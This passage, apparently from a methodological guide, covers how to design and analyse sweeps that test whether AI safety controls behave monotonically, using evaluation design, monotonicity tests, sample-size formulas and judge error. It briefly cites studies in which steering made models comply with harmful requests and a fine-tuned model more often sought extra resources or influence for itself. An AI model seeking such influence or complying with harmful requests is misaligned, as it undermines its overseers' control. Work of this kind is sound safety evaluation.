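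If the quadratic is right, spreading the responses over more settings makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Five evenly spaced settings need about 19% more responses than the optimal design to estimate the coefficients equally well, and eleven need about 44% more. The extra responses are worth collecting if the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the curve has an unexpected shape.

### Even spacing, midpoints and a random offset

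A space-filling design spreads the tested settings so that no part of the range is far from one of them. For a single control, this means spacing them evenly, which leaves the evaluator to choose only where to start.

Suppose the response curve has a dip 0.06 wide, from 0.42 to 0.48, and the evaluator tests every 0.1. If the settings are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, none falls in the dip, however many prompts the evaluator uses. If the evaluator instead draws a random offset between 0 and 0.1 and adds it to every setting, exactly one tested setting lands between 0.4 and 0.5, and it is equally likely to land anywhere in that stretch. The chance that it falls in the dip is

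$$\frac{0.06}{0.1} = 60\%$$

The result is the same wherever the dip lies, unless it is at the very edge of the range. The method works similarly for a control that accepts only whole percentages. The evaluator draws an offset from 0 to 9, and a dip that covers six consecutive percentages has a 60% chance of being tested. The evaluator should still test both ends of the range, because operators use them often.

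A second sweep with its own random offset would raise the chance of testing a setting in the dip to 84%. But if the second sweep uses the midpoints of the first, the spacing falls to 0.05 and at least one setting is certain to land in the dip. Random offsets protect against an unlucky placement of a coarse grid, but they don't replace a finer grid.

A tested setting can fall inside a dip without revealing it. If the dip is V-shaped, only its middle 0.03 is at least half as deep as its lowest point, so the chance that a tested setting lands there is 30%. An overall rise in the curve can also hide a dip. If the rate would otherwise climb 3 points per step, a setting 5 points below the trend is only 2 points below the previous setting.

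Midpoints between trained settings are especially worth testing because training never rewarded the model for behaving well there. The usual grid of eleven weights can miss all of them. For He and colleagues' model, it would repeat the training settings exactly. Testing 0.05, 0.15 and so on would add ten settings, each midway between two trained ones. Xie and colleagues drew a new combination of weights at every training step, so their model has no such gaps, and shifting the grid by a random amount makes more sense. For a blend of two finished models, the setting furthest from training is an even mix.

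### Three or more objectives

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one objective, and each edge gives one objective no weight. Chemists and food scientists work with the same triangle when they mix three ingredients, and in 1958 the statistician Henry Scheffé published experimental designs for it.

A simplex-lattice design divides each weight into $m$ equal steps and tests every combination that sums to one. For $q$ objectives, NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* gives the number of combinations as

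$$\frac{(q+m-1)!}{m!\,(q-1)!}$$

A simplex-centroid design for $q$ objectives tests each objective alone and every group of two or more at equal weights, which takes $2^q - 1$ combinations. For three objectives, these are the corners of a triangle, the midpoints of its edges and its centre.

| Objectives | Simplex-centroid | Lattice, steps of 1/3 | Lattice, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 66 |
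| 4 | 15 | 20 | 286 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 | 1,001 |

Most points in the smaller designs lie on the edges, where at least one objective has zero weight. In the ten-point lattice for three objectives, only the centre gives weight to all three, so NIST recommends adding interior points if the goal is to predict results for such blends. Xie and colleagues tested all 30 edge points of the 66-point lattice but only six interior points, spaced in steps of 0.2. An operator who wants mostly safe and helpful answers with a 10% weight on humour would be using a blend they did not test.

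#### What gives way when safety rises

Since the weights sum to one, raising the safety weight means lowering another, and the effect can depend on which one. NIST's handbook gives an example from yarn made of three plastics. Experimenters measured how far 15 samples stretched and fitted a quadratic to the results. Raising the share of polypropylene from 70% to 100% lowers the fitted stretch from 17.4 to 16.4 if the added polypropylene replaces polyethylene, but raises it from 12.3 to 16.4 if it replaces polystyrene.

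The same ambiguity affects a claim that safety rises with its weight. Cox's direction, named after the statistician David Cox, resolves it by keeping the other weights in proportion. Stat-Ease's *Trace Plot*, from the manual of an experimental-design program, defines it this way. If safety goes from $s$ to $s'$, every other weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-s'}{1-s}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for safety, 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.15 for humour. Raising safety to 0.6 along Cox's direction multiplies the other two by 2/3, to 0.30 and 0.10, which keeps their ratio at three to one. Along this path, the safety reward cannot fall if training is perfect and has no penalty, so a reversal points to the penalty, imperfect training or noise. Huang and colleagues followed Cox's direction from an even split when they raised one style weight and divided the remainder equally among the other four.

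Some operators set a minimum for one of the weights. Piepel's direction then keeps only the amounts that can still be cut in proportion. If helpfulness must stay at or above 0.3 in the example, those amounts are 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.15 for humour. Raising safety to 0.6 reduces both to 0.05, so the weights become 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.05 for humour. Cox's direction would take helpfulness below 0.3 before safety reached 0.7.

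One path doesn't cover the whole triangle, so an evaluator could follow three, keeping helpfulness and humour in ratios of 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. On each path, the evaluator would test safety weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The paths meet where safety has all the weight, so this takes 31 combinations, about as many as de las Heras Molins and colleagues used. Each path gives an ordinary response curve in which a fall has a clear meaning.

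Even along Cox's direction, a falling outcome needs careful interpretation when the rising weight belongs to another objective. Stat-Ease's *The Peculiar Math Behind Mixture Experiments* uses the example of a blend of three sugars with sweetness 1, 2 and 3. Adding more of the least sweet sugar makes the blend less sweet because it displaces sweeter sugars, even though it is sweet itself. Likewise, safety may fall as the humour weight rises only because the safety weight is shrinking, even if the jokes are harmless.

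### Checking order with few queries

Computer scientists have studied the similar problem of checking whether a long list is in order without reading all of it. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues proposed a method in "Spot-Checkers" (1998). *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) reports that they suggested using it for software quality assurance. For a safety control, the list contains the safe-response rate at each of $n$ settings, and reading an entry means measuring the rate at one setting.

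A test that skips entries cannot rule out a single misplaced one, so the goal is only to detect lists that are far from sorted. Rubinfeld and Tam (2024), in *Lecture 13*, call a list ε-close to sorted if deleting at most a fraction ε of its entries leaves the rest in order, and ε-far otherwise. The test must pass every sorted list and reject any ε-far list with probability at least 3/4.

Comparing random pairs of neighbouring settings can miss a large departure from monotonicity. Suppose the safe-response rate climbs from 50% to 75% over the first 50 of 100 settings, then drops back to 50% and climbs to 75% again over the other 50. About half the settings would have to be removed to leave the rest in order, but only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order. An evaluator who checked 20 of those pairs at random would miss the drop about 80% of the time.

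The method of Ergün and colleagues uses binary search. The evaluator picks a random setting, measures its rate, and then searches for that rate as if the list of rates were sorted. To do this, the evaluator measures the middle setting, moves to the half where the rate should be, and repeats. If the search leads away from the setting originally picked, the list isn't sorted.

Suppose seven settings have rates of 50, 60, 70, 55, 65, 75 and 85%, in that order. The evaluator picks the second setting, at 60%, and compares it with the middle one, the fourth, at 55%. The higher rate comes first, so the evaluator has found a reversal between two settings that aren't neighbours. Picking the third setting would also reveal a reversal, but picking any of the other five would not. A random pick therefore finds the fault with probability 2/7, which is also the smallest fraction of settings that must be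 removed to leave the rest in increasing order.

The general argument is short. If two settings both pass, their searches part at some midpoint whose rate lies between theirs, so the two are in the right order. All the passing settings together form a sorted list. If the whole list is ε-far from sorted, more than a share ε of settings must fail, and each round finds one with a probability above ε. After $2/\varepsilon$ rounds, the chance of having missed them all is

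$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 14\%$$

Each round takes about $\log_2 n$ measurements, so the total is of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. Lecture slides by Raskhodnikova credit this result to Ergün and colleagues and to Fischer.

For 101 whole percentages and ε = 0.1, this means 20 rounds of at most seven measurements. The searches share many midpoints, so these measurements, up to 140 in total, use only a little over 40 different settings on average. The saving is larger for a multiplier with thousands of possible values. The midpoints depend only on the position of the chosen setting, so the evaluator can list all the settings in advance and test them together. Such tests are called non-adaptive, and *Finding monotone patterns* notes that the best of them need a number of queries proportional to $\log n$.

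For a safety evaluator, the weakness of these tests is that "far" from monotone depends on how many settings would need different values and ignores how much safety falls. If safety drops by 40 points at two of 101 settings, the curve is only 2% away from monotone, and a test with ε = 0.1 is not guaranteed to detect the drop. A harmless one-point wobble over half the range can be much further from monotone. Raskhodnikova describes a variant for outcomes between 0 and 1 that measures distance by the size of the changes needed to make the curve monotone. But this distance is averaged over all settings, so the 40-point drop adds less than 1 point to it. These tests suit broad faults, such as a control that starts again halfway up. An evaluator needs closely spaced settings to find narrow, deep dips.

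#### When the answers are noisy

The test is guaranteed to pass every sorted list only if each value is measured exactly. Suppose the true safe-response rate is 70% at every setting, which counts as monotone. The measured rates will differ slightly by chance, so each comparison has about an even chance of coming out in the wrong order, and the test will almost certainly reject the curve.

The evaluator can restore a guarantee by ignoring small falls. Suppose the test uses 43 settings. By Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound on sampling error, about 1,490 independent responses per setting keep all the measured rates within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. If the evaluator then counts only falls of more than 10 points, a monotone curve passes at least 95% of the time. This requires about 64,000 responses in total. A true fall of more than 20 points between two compared settings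 leads to rejection with at least 95% probability, but the test may or may not detect smaller falls.

#### Several controls, and a search for counterexamples

Goldreich and colleagues extended this line of work to functions of many on/off inputs. A system with ten safety switches has 1,024 combinations, and 5,120 pairs of combinations that differ in a single switch. Their test samples these pairs at random and checks whether turning the switch on ever makes the outcome worse. For yes-or-no outcomes, the number of pairs required grows only in proportion to the number of switches.

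Another option is to test settings where a simpler model predicts a reversal. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) developed this approach for ordinary classifiers, such as a loan classifier that should never offer less to someone with a higher income. They query the classifier on mostly random inputs and train a decision tree to imitate it. They translate the tree into logical formulas and have a solver look for two inputs on which the tree breaks the rule. If the classifier also breaks the rule on that pair, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, they add the classifier's answers to the tree's training data and try again.

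In a comparison on 90 classifiers, the method found violations of monotonicity in 68, against 58 for random testing that spreads its cases out and 42 for a standard property-testing tool. It also found violations that both alternatives missed in two classifiers produced by an algorithm designed to guarantee monotonicity. But it missed violations in nine classifiers where at least one alternative found them. All nine came from two datasets on which the classifiers were inaccurate, and the trees probably approximated them poorly.

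For a safety control, the tree's inputs could be the setting and some features of the prompt, such as its topic, length, language and whether it contains a jailbreak. The solver might then return a candidate violation, such as safety falling between 0.6 and 0.7 on long medical questions. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, unlike Sharma and Wehrheim's classifiers, so the evaluator would have to confirm each candidate with many fresh responses. Their distinction between weak and strong monotonicity also applies to safety controls. Weak monotonicity compares inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, here the same prompt at two settings, while strong monotonicity lets everything else vary. No safety control could satisfy the strong kind, because a dangerous request at 0.8 may well get a less safe answer than an innocent one at 0.7.

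### Dividing the budget

The number of responses in a sweep is the number of settings times the number of prompts times the number of samples per prompt. With a fixed budget, increasing one of these numbers means reducing at least one of the others.

The cheapest improvement is to use the same prompts at every setting, as Khan and colleagues did with their 100. Some requests are much easier to refuse than others, and with a fresh set at each setting, the luck of the draw can look like an effect of the control. With $P$ shared prompts and $R$ samples of each, the variance of the measured difference between two settings is

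$$\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{PR}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the chance variation between responses to the same prompt, and $\tau^2$ is the variation between prompts in the effect of changing the setting. If each setting is tested on fresh prompts, the first term becomes $2\omega^2/P$, where $\omega^2$ is the variation between prompts in the safe-response rate and is usually much larger than $\tau^2$.

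Suppose the average rate is 70%, individual prompts' rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, and the effect of one step has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two settings, with 1,000 responses at each.

| Prompts × samples | Same prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 × 5 | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
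| 50 × 20 | 1.9 points | 7.1 points |

Adding prompts is always at least as good as drawing more samples per prompt for estimating the average. Repeated samples are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce or when the evaluator wants to know which individual prompts get worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 12 prompts with 32 samples each, which gives a good estimate for each prompt but a weak basis for claims about prompts in general. A set of prompts should also include varied phrasings, because rephrasing the prompts moved the refusal rate by 3 to 4 points in Khan and colleagues' pilot runs.

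The next choice is between more settings and more prompts. With 11,000 responses, one sample per prompt and the same assumptions as before, the options look like this:

| Evenly spaced settings | Prompts | Standard error of a difference | Chance of testing inside a dip 0.06 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,200 | 0.9 points | 24% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 60% |
| 21 | 524 | 1.9 points | 100% |
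| 41 | 268 | 2.6 points | 100%, at two or more settings |

Going from 11 settings to 21 adds half a point to the standard error but removes the risk of missing the dip between settings, which is worthwhile if the dip is 10 points deep. If the evaluator cares about 3-point falls, 21 settings may be too many for this budget. It makes sense to decide first on the narrowest and shallowest reversal that would matter, space the settings no further apart than its width, and then check whether the remaining budget is enough to detect a fall of that depth. An evaluator can also reserve part of the budget to test suspicious parts of the range more closely.

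The evaluator should plan for prompt category in the design and report a separate curve for each category. In the examples in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, refusals began at a lower strength for an unsafe query than for a safe one, so a pooled refusal rate would mix two different curves. Types of harm, and plain and jailbroken wordings, can differ just as much. The simplest plan is to take equal numbers of prompts from each category and run all of them at every setting. Dividing the 1,000 prompts in the eleven-setting design among five categories raises the standard error from 1.4 points for the pooled rate to 3.0 points within each category. An evaluator who needs an overall rate can weight the categories by how common they are in real use.

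A hosted model or an automated judge may change during a long sweep, so the evaluator should run the settings in random order, as the yarn experimenters did, rather than from lowest to highest. Discarding broken output, as Khan and colleagues did, can undo the benefit of using the same prompts at every setting. If strong steering breaks the text on some prompts more than others, the prompts left at a multiplier of 10 will differ from those left at 2. Counting broken output as a failure, as the safe-response rate does, keeps every prompt in the comparison.

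## How can a real reversal be told from noise?

A measured fall in safety suggests a real reversal only if it is larger than chance or a scoring error would produce. Chance alone often produces falls. If the true safe-response rate rises by 2 percentage points at each of ten steps, and the standard error of each measured difference is also 2 points, a sweep has more than an 80% chance of showing at least one fall.

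Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers and measured how often the model declined to seek extra resources or influence for itself. Compared with training on good advice only, this rate changed by −1.5 points at a 1% harmful share, 0.0 at 7.5%, −13.6 at 99% and −12.1 at 100%. The rate therefore rose by 1.5 points between 1% and 7.5%, and again between 99% and 100%. Neither rise is evidence of a real reversal, because the 95% intervals around these figures are 3 to 10 points wide.

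### Why a high correlation is not a test

Suppose an evaluator tests eleven settings and the outcomes are in perfect order, except that the sixth drops to the lowest of all. The five settings before it each move up one rank and the sixth moves down five, so the squared rank differences sum to 30. Spearman's correlation, the measure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues proposed for controllability, is

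$$1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{11 \times (11^2-1)} = 0.86$$

The rank correlation is 0.86 whether safety at the sixth setting drops by half a point or by 50, because it uses only the order of the values. Most readers would take 0.86 as a sign of a well-behaved control, even if the drop were large. A small p-value doesn't rule out a deep dip in the middle, because it shows only that the setting and the outcome are related.

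The correlation can also be close to zero or negative when nothing is wrong, because on a nearly flat curve the settings' results rank in a random order.

### How many prompts it takes to detect a fall

For two settings tested on separate prompts, the number of prompts needed at each is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true safe-response rates. At the 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall) $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% therefore requires 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 prompts per setting.

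An evaluator who checks all ten steps of an eleven-setting sweep has ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by testing each step at 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 2.81 and the requirement to about 333.

| True fall | Prompts per setting, one comparison | Prompts per setting, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 333 |
| 70% to 60% | 353 | 599 |
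| 90% to 85% | 683 | 1,158 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,838 | 6,510 |

These figures are for two-sided tests. An evaluator who decides in advance to look only for falls can use a one-sided test, which needs about 155 prompts for the first fall in the table.

Holm's procedure is a better correction than Bonferroni's because it also limits false alarms and never detects fewer falls. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison in an evaluation, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

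#### What pairing saves

Using the same prompts at both settings reduces the number needed. Suppose 12% of prompts go from safe to unsafe and 2% go the other way, so the safe rate falls from 90% to 80%. The variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13, compared with 0.25 for separate prompts. The evaluator needs about 102 prompts instead of 196, or 173 instead of 333 with ten comparisons. If results at the two settings were unrelated, 18% of prompts would get worse and 8% would get better, and using the same prompts would not reduce the number needed.

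Pairing typically cuts the variance by about half. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many evaluations, the paired variance is close to $p(1-p)$, half the unpaired variance. Two neighbouring settings of one control are probably more alike than two different models, so pairing them may cut the variance by more than half.

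Averaging several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Wang's rule also shows roughly how large a reversal had to be for published sweeps to detect it. Li and colleagues tested each multiplier on 100 harmful requests. At an attack success rate near 30%, the paired standard error is about 4.6 points. A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true change is 2.8 standard errors, so their sweep could not reliably detect a reversal smaller than about 13 points. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

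#### Noise that the formula leaves out

The formula applies only to independent prompts. Paraphrases of one request are not independent, so an evaluator who counts five of them as five separate prompts will underestimate the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The usual remedy is to treat each group of paraphrases as a single unit, as Kaplan does.

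Other sources of error don't shrink when the evaluator adds test prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points to the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. These choices may shift the estimate, and adding test prompts narrows the usual confidence intervals without correcting the shift, so the intervals miss the true value more often.

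Kaplan's null test checks the whole procedure with little effort by running the same model twice under identical conditions and comparing the results, which should differ only by chance. For one group of questions, 2 of 40 such comparisons had 95% intervals that excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. However, readings of the same model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who runs low settings on one server and high settings on another could mistake this variation for an effect of the control.

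The largest fall in a sweep is probably an overestimate, because the evaluator picked it for its size. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found a drop of about 18 points in one of seven kinds of behaviour, then wrote new questions for that behaviour and measured a drop of 12. A suspected reversal needs the same kind of retest, comparing the two settings on fresh prompts. This second test doesn't need a correction for the comparisons in the original sweep.

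### Testing the whole curve

Comparing only neighbouring settings can miss a gradual decline. In the made-up sweep below, the evaluator tested 300 separate prompts at each of five settings.

| Setting | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured safe-response rate | 40% | 72% | 66% | 63% | 90% |
| After the first pooling | 40% | 69% | 69% | 63% | 90% |
| Best monotone fit | 40% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 90% |

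The rate falls by 6 points (1.6 standard errors) and then by 3 (0.8 standard errors). Neither fall is significant alone, but together they total 9 points.

Isotonic regression finds the monotone curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the measured rates. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which computes this curve. Starting from the lowest setting, the algorithm finds the first fall, here from 72% to 66%, and replaces both rates with their average, 69%. The next rate, 63%, is below 69%, so the algorithm averages all three and gets 67%. The last rate is above 67%, so the algorithm stops. If the settings had different numbers of prompts, the algorithm would weight the averages by those numbers.

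The further the measured rates are from this fit, the stronger the evidence against monotonicity. A suitable measure of the distance is

$$T = \sum_j \frac{n_j\,(y_j-\hat y_j)^2}{\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)} = \frac{300\,(0.05^2+0.01^2+0.04^2)}{0.67 \times 0.33} = 5.7$$

where $y_j$ is the measured rate, $\hat y_j$ the fitted rate and $n_j$ the number of prompts at setting $j$. To judge whether 5.7 is large, the evaluator uses a bootstrap. The computer takes a monotone curve as the truth, draws 300 new responses per setting from it, fits a monotone curve to them and calculates $T$. After thousands of repetitions, the share of simulated values that reach 5.7 is the p-value. If the real sweep used the same prompts at every setting, the simulation must preserve that link by redrawing whole prompts, each with its results at all settings.

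#### Which monotone curve to simulate

The answer depends heavily on which curve the evaluator assumes is true. About 12% of simulations reach 5.7 if the curve is flat, but only about 3% do with the fitted curve in the table. At the 5% level, the evaluator would therefore report a reversal only when assuming the fitted curve.

No monotone curve produces more false alarms than a flat one, because any real rise between two settings makes it less likely that chance will put them in the wrong order. A test calibrated on a flat curve therefore keeps the false-alarm rate within its intended limit for any monotone curve. But the test is too cautious when most of the curve climbs steeply, as here, because it allows for chance falls between 40% and 72% that would almost never happen.

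Simulating from the fitted curve avoids that waste, but some steps in the fit may be noise, in which case the simulation produces too few accidental falls. Chetverikov (2012) notes in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* that Wang and Meyer proposed a test of this kind in 2011 but did not prove that it keeps to its stated error rate.

Any plot of an isotonic fit should also show the raw rates, because the method assumes a monotone curve and so can't show a reversal. The fit can also be a poor guide to choosing a setting. Interpolating the fit above gives 0.87 as the setting where safety reaches 75%. Oron and Flournoy's centred version, which replaces each flat stretch with a single point in its middle, gives 0.74. But the measured rate at 0.8 was only 63%.

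### Tests for many closely spaced settings

An evaluator might also test 101 settings with 50 responses at each. The rate at each setting is then very noisy, so it makes sense to combine neighbouring settings before looking for a fall. Statisticians have several ways to do this.

Bowman, Jones and Gijbels (1998) find the least smoothing that makes the fitted curve monotone. If it takes a lot, the dip is probably real. The method is easy to explain and plot, but *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) reports an objection by Hall and Heckman that it does badly when the true curve has flat or nearly flat stretches. Response curves for safety controls often have these, for example where a model already refuses almost everything.

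Hall and Heckman (2000) fit straight lines to short runs of neighbouring points and look for the steepest downward slope. Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart (2000) count how many pairs of nearby points are in the wrong order. Chetverikov shows that this count can miss a real decline if the spread of the noise changes with the setting, because it ignores the size of each difference. The objection applies to graded scores, such as harmfulness from 1 to 5, but not to single responses labelled safe (1) or unsafe (0), because the sign of a difference between two such labels equals the difference itself.

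Chetverikov's own test tries windows of many widths at many places. The five-setting example shows why the width matters. In each window, the test adds up the differences in safety between every lower and higher setting and divides the sum by its standard error. A positive score means safety falls as the setting rises. The test keeps the largest score from all the windows.

| Settings in the window | Score, in standard errors |
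|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −5.0 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | −11.9 |

Only the window from 0.4 to 0.8 fits the fall. The narrow windows contain too little of it, and the wide ones include enough of the rise on either side to hide it.

Testing more windows means each needs a higher score to count as significant. Five settings allow ten windows, so with a Bonferroni correction the score would have to exceed 2.58, and a score of 2.4 is not significant. Chetverikov's test then discards the windows where safety clearly rises, since they can't plausibly produce a false alarm. This removes five of the ten windows and lowers the threshold to about 2.33, which makes the fall significant. Chetverikov proves that, in large samples, this selection does not raise the false-alarm rate above the intended level.

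| Test | Looks for | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, Jones and Gijbels | The smoothing needed to remove every fall | A quick visual check | Flat stretches |
| Hall and Heckman | The steepest local downward slope | Curves with flat stretches | Cautious when most of the curve rises |
| Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart | Nearby pairs in the wrong order | Safe/unsafe labels, with a known width of dip | One window width; uneven noise in graded scores |
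| Chetverikov | The worst fall over many windows | Dips of unknown place and width | More computation |

If earlier work suggests a dip in a particular range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, an evaluator should restrict the windows to that range. This lowers the threshold and makes a real dip easier to detect, provided the evaluator chooses the range before seeing the results.

Some other tests, including the one in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014), assume bell-shaped noise with the same spread at every setting. Safe-response rates don't meet that assumption because their spread changes with the rate. With 50 responses, the standard error is 7 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 3 percentage points at 95%.

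### Quadratic fits and the two-lines test

Many researchers look for a reversal by fitting a quadratic. If the fitted curve bends downwards and peaks inside the tested range, they conclude that the outcome rises and then falls. Simonsohn (2018) argued in *Two Lines* that this inference is invalid, because a quadratic has to turn somewhere even if the true curve only levels off. Chetverikov warns that a test based on a quadratic "may severely over-reject" when the true curve has another shape.

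Suppose the true safe-response rates at settings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 40, 80, 90, 92 and 93%. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at 97% near a setting of 0.74, then falls to 90% at a setting of 1. With enough responses, that fall will be highly statistically significant, even though the true rate never falls.

Simonsohn's alternative splits the settings at a breakpoint and fits a separate straight line to each side. The test detects a reversal only if both slopes are individually significant and have opposite signs. In this example both lines slope upwards, so it correctly detects no reversal.

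If the true curve is close to a parabola, the quadratic uses the data more efficiently than two separate lines, and a lack-of-fit test can detect a bad match. Here, the fitted curve misses the true rates by up to 7 points. The two-lines test looks for only one change of direction, so it can miss a dip in a curve that turns more than once. In the earlier sweep, with rates of 40, 72, 66, 63 and 90%, both lines slope upwards wherever the evaluator puts the break, and the test misses the dip. The two-lines test suits a steering vector whose effect might rise to a peak and then decline. Preference weights could produce dips anywhere, so they need a test that searches the whole curve.

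### Showing that any fall is small

A sweep that finds no significant reversal may have been too small to detect one. With 50 separate prompts per setting, a test at the 5% level has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Evaluators can make a stronger claim if they choose in advance the largest fall they would tolerate, then show that the data rule out a larger one. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

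For two settings, the evaluator calculates an upper limit on the fall,

$$(y_1-y_2) + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

and compares it with the tolerable fall. Suppose the measured fall is 1 point and the tolerable fall is 5. With a standard error of 2 points, the upper limit is 4.3 and the control passes. With a standard error of 3, the limit is 5.9 and it doesn't, although neither result is a significant reversal. A small study now counts against the control instead of in its favour.

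Claiming that no step has an intolerable fall requires every step to pass. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a control with a bad step would pass at that step at most 5% of the time. However, a good control can fail by chance at any step, so testing them all takes more prompts. If the true rate is 90% throughout and the tolerable fall is 5 points, one comparison needs about 445 separate prompts per setting for an 80% chance of passing. For the same chance of passing all ten steps of an eleven-setting sweep, about 985 per setting are enough. Pairing should roughly halve both numbers.

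If the evaluator compares only neighbouring settings, small falls can accumulate. Ten falls of 4 points would each be tolerable but would add up to 40 points. The evaluator should therefore compare every setting with every higher one. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, and about 1,350 separate prompts per setting would give a flat curve an 80% chance of passing all 55 comparisons.

The resulting claim covers only the conditions tested. At a 75% harmful share, with step-by-step reasoning on, Kaplan's model declined to seek extra resources or influence about as often as one trained on good advice. The difference was −1.2 points, and its interval of −3.2 to +1.4 rules out a fall of 5 points. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse, so an operator who turns off reasoning to save money couldn't rely on the first result.

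### When the scoring creates or hides a reversal

All these tests assume that the safe and unsafe labels are correct. If the scoring method makes different errors at different settings, a larger sample reduces the random noise in the measured curve but doesn't correct those errors.

#### Broken text

Scorers disagree about how to count the gibberish that strong steering produces. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 responses at each of two settings. The lower setting gives 70 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 10 gibberish responses, and the higher one gives 60 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 35 gibberish responses.

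| Measure | Lower setting | Higher setting | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, counting anything that isn't a refusal | 30% | 40% | Less safe |
| Attack success, counting only harmful answers | 20% | 5% | Safer |
| Safe-response rate | 70% | 60% | Less safe |

The scorer in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) counts any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so the researchers flag a response as degenerate if one token makes up more than 40% of it or if fewer than 30% of its tokens are distinct. Li and colleagues give their judge model a separate category for incomprehensible responses. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts steering as successful only if the response is coherent and shows the intended behaviour.

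Screening out degenerate text doesn't account for every reversal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a strength that protected one model made a more sensitive one comply with harmful requests and also produce degenerate text. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and degenerate text separately at each setting lets readers see which of them caused a change.

#### Keyword scorers

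The phrase search that Khan and colleagues used to count refusals missed many real ones. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows the opposite error, in which a keyword scorer counted responses that weren't refusals. The study blended the parameters of Llama-2-7B, a base model with no safety training, with those of its chat version. With the chat model's prompt format, the base model often repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the scorer counted this as refusing.

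Such an error at one end of the range could create a false reversal. If a small step towards the chat model stopped the repetition but did not yet produce real refusals, the measured attack success rate would rise even though the model had become no more dangerous. Reading a few dozen responses at each end of the range would reveal the problem.

#### Judge error that changes with the setting

Most evaluators now use another language model as the judge. Suppose it flags a share TPR of the truly harmful responses and, by mistake, a share FPR of the harmless ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

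$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) \times \text{true rate}$$

If both error rates stay constant along the sweep, they make differences between settings look smaller but can't change the order of the settings. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 6, so the evaluator needs nearly three times as many responses to detect it.

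If the judge's error rates change with the setting, the measured curve can move in the opposite direction from the true one. Suppose the true harmful rate falls from 20% to 15% as the setting rises, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses throughout. If its false positive rate is 5% at the lower setting and 15% at the higher one, the measured harmful rate rises from 22% to 26%. A judge that becomes more lenient as the setting rises could also hide a real loss of safety.

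Steering changes a model's style, and judges are sensitive to style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of responses could increase the rate at which a judge missed harmful ones by as much as 24 percentage points. *Style Over Substance* (2026) changed the framing around responses but not their content, and some judges' verdicts flipped. A safety control that makes a model more apologetic as the setting rises could therefore look more effective than it is.

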